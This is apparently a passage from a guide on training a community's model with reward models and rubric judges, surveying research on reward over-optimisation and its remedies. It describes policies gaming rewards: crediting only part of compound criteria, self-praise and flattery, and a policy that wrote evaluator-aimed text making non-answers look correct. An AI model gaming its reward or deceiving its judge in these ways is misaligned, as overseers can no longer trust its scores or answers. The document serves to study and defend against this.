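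Two reward models are easier to compare when the group tests them on the same pairs, because it can ignore the pairs on which they agree. Suppose they disagree on 40 of the 200 pairs, and the first is right on 26 of those and the second on 14, which makes the first six percentage points more accurate overall. Two equally good reward models would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so the group shouldn't pay much more for the first one on this evidence. With three labels per pair and two minutes per label, the labeling would take 20 hours, or one hour for each of the 20 held-out members.

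The group should then test the reward model on answers from the policy it plans to train, because a judge or reward model can do well on fixed pairs and still fail in training. The policy could generate 16 answers to each of 50 held-out questions, and members could compare the highest-scoring answer with one picked at random. This test needs no training and also shows whether the scores vary enough for the policy to learn from them. If all 16 answers about the missed curfew tell the man to talk to his parole officer, members would have to write some examples that recommend a lawyer and train the policy to imitate them before starting reinforcement learning.

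## How training exploits an imperfect reward

Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers already puts some pressure on a reward. Suppose each score equals the answer's true quality plus an error, and the errors average zero over all the policy's answers. They don't average zero among the top scorers, because an answer can reach the top by being good or by being overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the effect for the case where quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent and follow bell curves. For an answer with score $s$,

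$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\bar q+(s-\bar s)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

where the bars mark averages. If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better. Choosing by score still helps, but half as much as the scores suggest.

Selection does more damage when it reaches answers unlike any that people labelled. Suppose Second Life Project's members preferred answers that mentioned legal help once or twice over answers that never did. A reward model could learn to reward mentions. It might then give the highest score to an answer with fifteen mentions and no usable advice, even though the members never saw an answer like that.

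Best-of-N can pick an answer that the reward overrates only if the original model writes one. Reinforcement learning also changes what the policy writes, so a kind of overrated answer that at first appears once in a thousand attempts can become the policy's usual reply. Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when the reward keeps rising but the true quality of the answers falls.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

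Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this rise and fall, but human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the small reward models and treated the large reward model's score as the true reward.

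They measured the distance from the starting policy as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and found that two formulas fitted the true score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The score is zero at the start. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the early gain, and $\beta$ reflects the harm that later outweighs it. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, so $N$, the number of answers, determines the distance. The next table uses invented values, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$.

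| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, which is 2 here. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 16. In reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, it reaches 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, and the whole gain is lost by 7.4. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so the peak doesn't show up in the training log.

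Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. More labels helped too, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the study found no explicit law for the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A hundred members could label 2,500 pairs, which is only slightly more, although today's base models are much stronger and may need fewer.

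A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given KL distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct methods like DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score.

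Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What a judge wrongly credits

Rubrics make errors easier to locate because the judge gives a verdict on every criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and scientific prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge (the weak judge), and others used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed a *reference judge*, which evaluates answers but plays no part in training.

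Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 13, the rate is 65%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

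| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

According to the panel, about two-thirds of the policy's new credit was undeserved by the end of the medical run with the weak judge. The training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, which uses doctors' rubrics, diverged from the training reward in the same way. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint. Larger policies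 of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the error in each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, then grouped the descriptions into three types. The examples below are invented for the curfew question.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells the user to contact a lawyer and to check for a deadline | "Ring a lawyer." |
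| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the lawyer should come first | "Ring a lawyer before your parole officer." |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | Tells the user to contact a lawyer before the parole officer | "Lawyers and parole officers both deal with missed curfews." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each kind of error made up nearly the same share for both judges, and those shares barely changed during training. A better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them. The last example would be the most serious problem for Second Life Project, because the answer mentions everything in the principle but recommends nothing.

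### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy trained with the strong judge in the medical run to the model it started from. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

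The rubric-free judges, scoring from 1 to 7, rated the policy 1.07 points higher on completeness after training. They rated it 0.85 points lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. Its answers had become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The likely explanation is that the rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% on faults it should avoid. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, since they did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics. The rubric-free judges may also have their own biases.

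The imbalance is natural, because people can list what a good answer includes far more easily than all the ways it can go wrong. The three curfew criteria don't cover invented facts, so a policy could earn full marks with an answer that recommends a lawyer, makes up a 48-hour reporting deadline and leaves out the therapist. A better judge would not help, because the answer meets the rubric as written.

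### A warning sign inside the policy

A panel of frontier judges is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalisation gap*, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. They place the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers $o$ to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric $C$ in view and without it:

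$$\Delta=\operatorname{average}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x,C)}{|o|}\right]$$

Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is then $\log(0.40/0.50)$, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.46, the gap shrinks to about −0.08. The policy now answers almost as it would if it could read the rubric, which suggests that it has learned the rubric's criteria.

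Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward rose almost to the end. Someone watching the gap would have known roughly when to stop training.

The signal doesn't show which criteria the policy is exploiting. It also tracked the panel's score under the rubric, so it presumably can't detect faults that the rubric omits. Each configuration had only one training run, and nobody has yet tested the gap on a rubric about values.

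### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. This team, from Meta and Yale, is not the one that built Skywork-Reward-V2. As in the 2022 experiments, a larger model's scores served as the ground truth. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, either directly or after reasoning in the larger model's style.

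The judges that scored directly failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score from their training judge, while GPT-OSS-120B rated them lower and lower. Using a larger judge only delayed this decline, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B prevented it.

With the reasoning judges, GPT-OSS-120B's ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, without the usual collapse. When the researchers read the answers, they found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had stopped doing what users asked. In the hundred or so examples they inspected, it consistently wrote text aimed at the evaluator that made a non-answer look like a correct one. GPT-OSS-120B kept rating these answers highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern.

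The outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, it preferred them to the baseline model's answers about 90% of the time, which placed the small policy above Gemini 2.5. Two policies built on Qwen models scored lower there, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

Accuracy on a fixed test would not have revealed this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly reached 87.8, slightly higher than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at 85.9. Another 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned but had not learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, reached 85.1 and led to the usual decline.

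The strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments was the same GPT-OSS-120B. It held up there over several hundred steps, but the deceptive outputs took 700 or more to emerge. Longer training might have made it fail too, though neither study tested that. A community can't rely only on a rising score from a reference judge, and its members also need to read some of the answers.

### Planted biases and how soon training finds them

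Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. Any growing gap between the combined reward and the first judge's score must come from the planted bias.

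They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on two sets of prompts. The table shows the step at which exploitation set in.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction-following prompts | Medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases that bless the user | Not exploited | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed layout | 301 | Not exploited |

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The researchers suspect that in the other two the feature was too rare for the policy to come across it in time. How soon the policy exploited a feature seems to depend on how closely the feature was associated with good answers early in training. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in failed ones. On the medical prompts, the ratio was 1.02 for blessings, 0.91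 for the chosen words and 0.57 for self-praise, and the policy exploited them in that order. Ordinary training already promotes whatever accompanies good answers, so the policy produces those features more often and receives the bonus sooner. The instruction-following prompts showed the same pattern, but the evidence comes from only six cases.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The fixed layout was the exception, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. Even when instructed to use that layout, the original model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

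Exploiting the bias also made the policies worse. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with a clean judge raised the score to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Such damage can fail to show up on general benchmarks. After training on the instruction-following prompts, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained with a clean judge, perhaps because Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores to the same habits.

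### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions from HealthBench. They also trained the largest policy on legal and financial questions from PRBench, a similar benchmark. Twelve models served as judges during training, and three frontier models not used in training then scored the resulting policies.

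Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge averaged only 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost about 45 cents per 1,000 tasks, while having Claude Opus 4.6 grade one criterion at a time would have cost $133. The table shows some results on the harder HealthBench questions. Agreement with the frontier models is an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

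| Training judge | Agreement | Policy with 8 billion parameters | Policy with 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The results Plesner and colleagues report are less encouraging than their paper's title suggests. Two judges had the same agreement of 0.76, but training with one led to a score of 0.34 and training with the other to 0.08, a failure they could not explain. The smallest policy trained with LFM2 24B ended up writing answers about one token long. Some cheap judges are therefore good enough, but agreement on a fixed set of answers doesn't reliably identify them.

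The finding is also limited in scope. All the tasks were professional questions with expert rubrics, and none concerned a community's values. The researchers studied errors that the judges naturally made, but did not sort them by type or test specifically for reward hacking. The medical runs lasted about 100 steps and the legal and financial ones about 50. Answers to the legal and financial questions grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly 4,900, just below the 5,000-token cap, and the researchers can't say whether the extra text was useful. The final evaluation also used rubrics, so it could not detect the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues saw when they removed the rubrics.

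### Random and systematic errors

One possible way to reconcile these studies is that training tolerates random errors but not systematic ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. The algebra for random errors is simple. If a judge accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, right answers earn more than wrong ones by an average of

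$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the difference, $J$, is 0.7. Training is slower than with a perfect judge but still moves in the right direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH500 when the rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, so tolerance for wrong rewards varies between models.

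The rate of a systematic error can change during training. Suppose a judge gives full credit to every answer that contains the phrase "legal counsel", whatever the advice. If only 5% of answers contain the phrase at first, the judge looks accurate. Once the policy includes it in every answer, all answers earn the same reward, and the policy can't learn anything more from that reward.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly. They used TRL to train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and a small Qwen3 model on sums with decimals, whose answers a program can always check, and added errors of their choosing to the reward.

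| Error in the reward | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

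Gupta and Joshi report a true accuracy of 85.6% with a correct reward, 64.3% when the reward mistakenly favoured the word "Certainly", and 0.6% when it mistakenly favoured "python". Rewarding "Certainly" did limited harm because answers that began with it mostly went on to do the sum properly. Accuracy fell much further with "python" because the policy worked the word in by writing something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result.

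A policy can often work around a reward that wrongly rejects good answers. When the reward rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese. The reward's overall error rate poorly predicted how well training went. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the reward accepted, so that it covered only one side of the right answer. The reward then made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the one-sided range led the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

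This explains the controlled experiments well, but not all of the disagreement over cheap judges. Plesner and colleagues used real judges, whose errors are unlikely to be random, and Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge agreed with its panel about as often as Gemma 4 26B agreed with the frontier models. The length of training may explain more of the disagreement. The policy trained with the weak judge kept improving on HealthBench until step 200, so a run that stopped at step 100 would have looked like a success. In CHERRL, four of the six exploited biases took more than 100 steps to appear. Steps differ in size between studies, and no experiment has tested this explanation. If it is right, the two findings could both be correct, because a cheap judge can be good enough for a short run and fail in a longer one.

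Chance also affects whether training collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten otherwise identical runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

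### When the reward concerns values

The best-documented example outside mathematics and rubrics is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed human preference data collected by Anthropic. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising against models of those preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

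Researchers suspect that the preference signal causes at least part of this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that most of the evidence is observational and often can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found evidence for part of the mechanism, since all five often gave the top score to a user's wrong suggestion. But they did not train policies on those scores.

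Sycophancy differs from the errors in the arithmetic experiments because it can come from the labels. If members tend to prefer the answer that reassures them, a more accurate reward model will learn that preference more faithfully, and a reference judge that matches the members' labels won't flag it. Gao and colleagues noted that their method could not capture the gap between people's labels and what they want.

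A policy could exploit a reward based on Second Life Project's charter in several ways. The answers in the table are invented, and none of the studies measured these behaviours with a community's charter.

| Behaviour | Possible answer | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "You know your parole officer better than anyone, so trust your instinct and ring him." | Human preferences and reward models that favour agreement |
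| Reciting the charter | "I always put legal counsel first. Your parole officer can tell you what to do next." | Judges that credit an answer for touching on the right topic |
| Praising its own compliance | "This advice fully respects your community's principles." | The self-praise bias in CHERRL |
| Adding safe-sounding extras | Correct advice, followed by six disclaimers and an invented deadline | Longer answers with more false claims in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs |
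| Applying the principle everywhere | A suggestion to consult a lawyer before cooking rice | None |

Reciting the charter is probably the easiest of these for a policy to learn. An answer that follows the principle about legal counsel will often mention it, so charter language and good advice should appear together early in training. In CHERRL, the policy soonest exploited features that appeared alongside good answers. The arithmetic experiments suggest that training would then be more likely to stall than to collapse, because charter language, like "Certainly" and unlike "python", doesn't stop the policy from giving a sound answer. The reward would approach its maximum and the answers would sound more and more like the charter, while the advice to the man who missed his curfew stopped improving. This is a prediction from two studies on other subjects. A community could test it by removing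 the charter's phrases from a sample of answers and asking members to compare the advice that remains.

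## Methods that make a reward harder to exploit

A policy can learn to recite a charter because the same judge rewards the same wording at every step. A group can make this harder by combining judges, changing the rubric, using a program to check some criteria, or stopping training before the exploit spreads. Almost all the evidence on these methods comes from medicine, science and general chat.

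### Disagreement between judges

Averaging several judges' scores may not make up for an unreliable judge. *Judging the Judges*, the October 2026 study with the bone marrow criterion, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on medical prompts. The policy scored 0.296 on HealthBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with the average of the two judges' scores.

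The study's own method, RaRE, adds two rules. The first gives more weight to a confident judge. The software reads how probable a judge finds each rating from 1 to 5, and calculates the expected rating $E_j$ and the variance $V_j$. The reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_jE_j}{\sum_j c_j},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

The second rule drops an answer if the highest and lowest expected ratings are too far apart. In the medical runs, the limit was 30% of the four-point range, or 1.2 points. The software gives a dropped answer the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, so the dropped answer's advantage is zero.

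The experiments used two judges, but the formulas also work for three. Suppose three judges rate two answers to the man who missed his curfew. Answer A is "Ring legal aid first, and check whether you have a deadline to report." Answer B is "Lawyers and parole officers both deal with missed curfews."

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Plain average | Weighted average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
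| A | 4 | 4 | 3 (torn between 2 and 4) | 3.67 | 3.80 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3 |

Judge 3 has a variance of 1 on answer A, so its rating gets half the weight of the others. Both averages still rank the useless answer first. The second rule drops B because its spread exceeds 1.2. If these were the only two answers, the policy would learn nothing, since there would be no other answer to compare A with. The study used eight answers per prompt, which would usually leave others for comparison.

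Using both rules, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, raised the HealthBench score to 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge and 0.330 for confidence weighting alone. Because GPT-4o-mini had also graded the final answers, the researchers regraded them with a model from another company, and RaRE still came first. In science, RaRE's lead over the best single judge (0.412 to 0.406) was not statistically significant.

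The limit on disagreement needs careful tuning. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts with Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, a limit of 30% gave a score of 0.330, while 35% gave 0.273. A limit of 15% gave 0.251, below the untrained model's 0.266. Such large swings make it uncertain how much of RaRE's 0.025 lead in medicine would remain if the experiment were repeated.

Judge fees for a 100-step run were $4.46. Using GPT-4o as the single judge cost $18.42 and produced a worse policy. However, confidence weighting requires the judge's probabilities, which Gemini's provider doesn't supply and DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped returning during the project. A group that runs an open judge on its own hardware would avoid this problem.

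Dropping answer B also discards Judge 3's correct objection, so the policy receives no penalty for writing B. The researchers warn that the rule could remove cases where only one judge notices a safety problem. Members could read a sample of the dropped answers to see where the criteria need work.

### Why judges from one family share errors

Disagreement can reveal an error only if at least one judge avoids it. Models from one developer often share pretraining text, preference data or a base model, so a phrase that fools one may well fool the others. If the errors of $K$ judges each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

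$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With three independent judges, the variance falls to a third of its original value. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 87%.

The regrading in *Judging the Judges* suggests that this happens in practice. When the grader changed from GPT-4o-mini to a model from another company, the policy trained with GPT-4o as its judge lost 5.1 points out of 100, and the one trained with GPT-4o-mini lost 3.1. Policies trained with a single DeepSeek, Gemini or Qwen judge lost between 0.7 and 2.0 points. The first two policies had apparently learned something that GPT models in particular score highly.

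Choosing judges from different companies should therefore help, but those judges can still share errors, as the political judges in *PoliticsBench* did. The standard advice to call a parole officer is probably in every large model's training data. If all three judges prefer it, they will agree and the rule will drop nothing. Second Life Project would need its members' verdicts to detect this shared error.

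### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single judge and varies which criteria count. At each training step, the software removes a random share of a prompt's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. All answers to the prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward on steps that omit that criterion. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

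They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored the policies on separate benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
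| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Criterion dropout changed the best score only slightly but reduced the later decline. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a score of 27.7, slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse still, at 27.0.

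Most of these results come from single runs. The largest medical gain came from a 4-billion-parameter policy, which scored 26.2 with half the criteria dropped and 23.2 with none dropped. A second run with dropout scored 23.1, so the gain disappeared. The science results are more convincing because the gains are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward naming a lawyer and the software drops each with probability 0.5, it drops both only a quarter of the time. A variant called *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the reward for naming a lawyer disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons, although the largest gain was measured against the weak second run.

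The training rubrics averaged nearly 30 criteria. The software could not drop any criteria from a rubric with only the three about curfew, and it could drop half only from a rubric with at least six. A community would also want to keep its central criterion at every training step. If a step dropped the criterion about legal counsel, an answer that sends the man straight to his parole officer could earn the highest reward. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting some criteria from dropout but have not tested it.

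### Penalties, and rubrics that change during training

If a rubric rewards content but overlooks faults, negative criteria can penalise those faults, but only the ones that someone anticipated. For the curfew question, members could penalise answers that contain an invented deadline, praise for their own advice, or a referral to a lawyer when the user only asked what time to arrive.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for new faults and strengths in the policy's answers during training. For each prompt, they pair eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into weighted criteria. They then remove duplicates and add about eight new criteria to the rubric before updating the policy.

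They also give a mathematical reason to expect this to help. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them. If $g_U$ is the update that the true reward would produce and $g_R$ the one that the rubric produces, then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{omitted}}|w_i|$$

The possible error in the update shrinks as the weight of the omitted criteria shrinks. This holds only if the new criteria belong to the true reward, and a language model judges whether they do.

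The tests used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, with fixed human-written rubrics as the baseline. In the table, "earlier version" means the policy either before training or just before the latest update.

| Reward | AlpacaEval wins | Wins corrected for length | Expert science rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 |
| Fixed rubric plus a standard list of requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 |
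| New criteria, compared with the policy before training | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 |
| New criteria, compared with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 |

The revised rubrics did best, but most of their apparent gain in conversation disappears after correcting for length. Using the same list of requirements for every prompt helped less consistently, which suggests that penalties work better when they fit the prompt.

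A community would give up some control by letting o3-mini add criteria during training. If the model tends toward the standard advice, it could add a criterion that rewards honesty with the parole officer, and training would begin to use it within minutes. Members could keep control of the charter if training paused every hundred steps for them to approve new criteria, but this would be slower. Rewriting rubrics separately for each prompt also takes more compute with every round, and *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) notes that the model comparing answers can misjudge those whose quality it can't verify.

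### Separating excellent answers from good ones

A rubric may reliably reject bad answers and still fail to rank good ones. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why this weakness matters most late in training. Under the KL-penalty formula with $\beta=0.1$, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1.0 grows 148 times as much as that of one with a reward of 0.5, so the policy ends up writing almost only top-scoring answers.

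Suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a perfect reward and $\beta=0.1$, their formula gives an average quality of 0.90. If the reward reverses the order of the best 40% of answers, the average falls to 0.69. Reversing the worst 40% barely changes the average. With $\beta=1$, which keeps the policy much closer to its starting point, reversing the best 40% lowers the average by only about 0.01. An error in ranking the best answers can therefore go unnoticed in a short run but greatly reduce quality in a longer one.

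The remedy starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt. Strong models write 16 answers, and the software scores them. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and edits the rubric to capture what separates them, and the cycle repeats. For the curfew question, both top answers might recommend a lawyer and mention the deadline, but only one might explain what to do if no lawyer replies in time, so GPT-4.1 would add that as a criterion.

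The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with these rubrics. Win rates are against the finished Qwen3 model of the same size.

| Rubric | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| Refined on one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
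| Refined on four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. On pairs of strong answers, these rubrics gave the preferred answer a higher score only 47.9% of the time (counting ties as errors), up from 40.3%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the HealthBench scores are better evidence of real improvement.

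Weaker answers were also useful because they led to new penalties more often than excellent answers did. Excellent answers more often led GPT-4.1 to split a complex criterion into parts. A community could use both kinds, but its members should decide which answers are excellent, since the strongest general models may all give advice the members distrust.

### Criteria that a program can check

Praising its own advice doesn't help a policy when a program marks the answer by comparing two values. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program for each criterion that can be checked this way and a judge for the rest. For a checkable criterion, a language model first extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a name, without seeing the correct value. The program then compares the two.

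With these methods, a program can check only a value that appears in the answer. If a model output "yes, the advice is sound", a program could confirm the word "yes", but the verdict would still be the model's opinion.

The scoring was tested on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 designed to fool the scorer. On the latter, the scorer wrongly gave credit on 21.2% of criteria without the programs and 18.0% with them. The rate rose to 22.4% when the extracting model could also see the correct values, apparently because it sometimes copied them. Accuracy on ordinary answers stayed at about 95% throughout, so a test on those alone would have missed the difference.

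The method also stops minor merits from compensating for a serious failure. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Across 15 benchmarks of questions about images, policies trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than those trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The gain comes from the whole method, including the richer rubrics.

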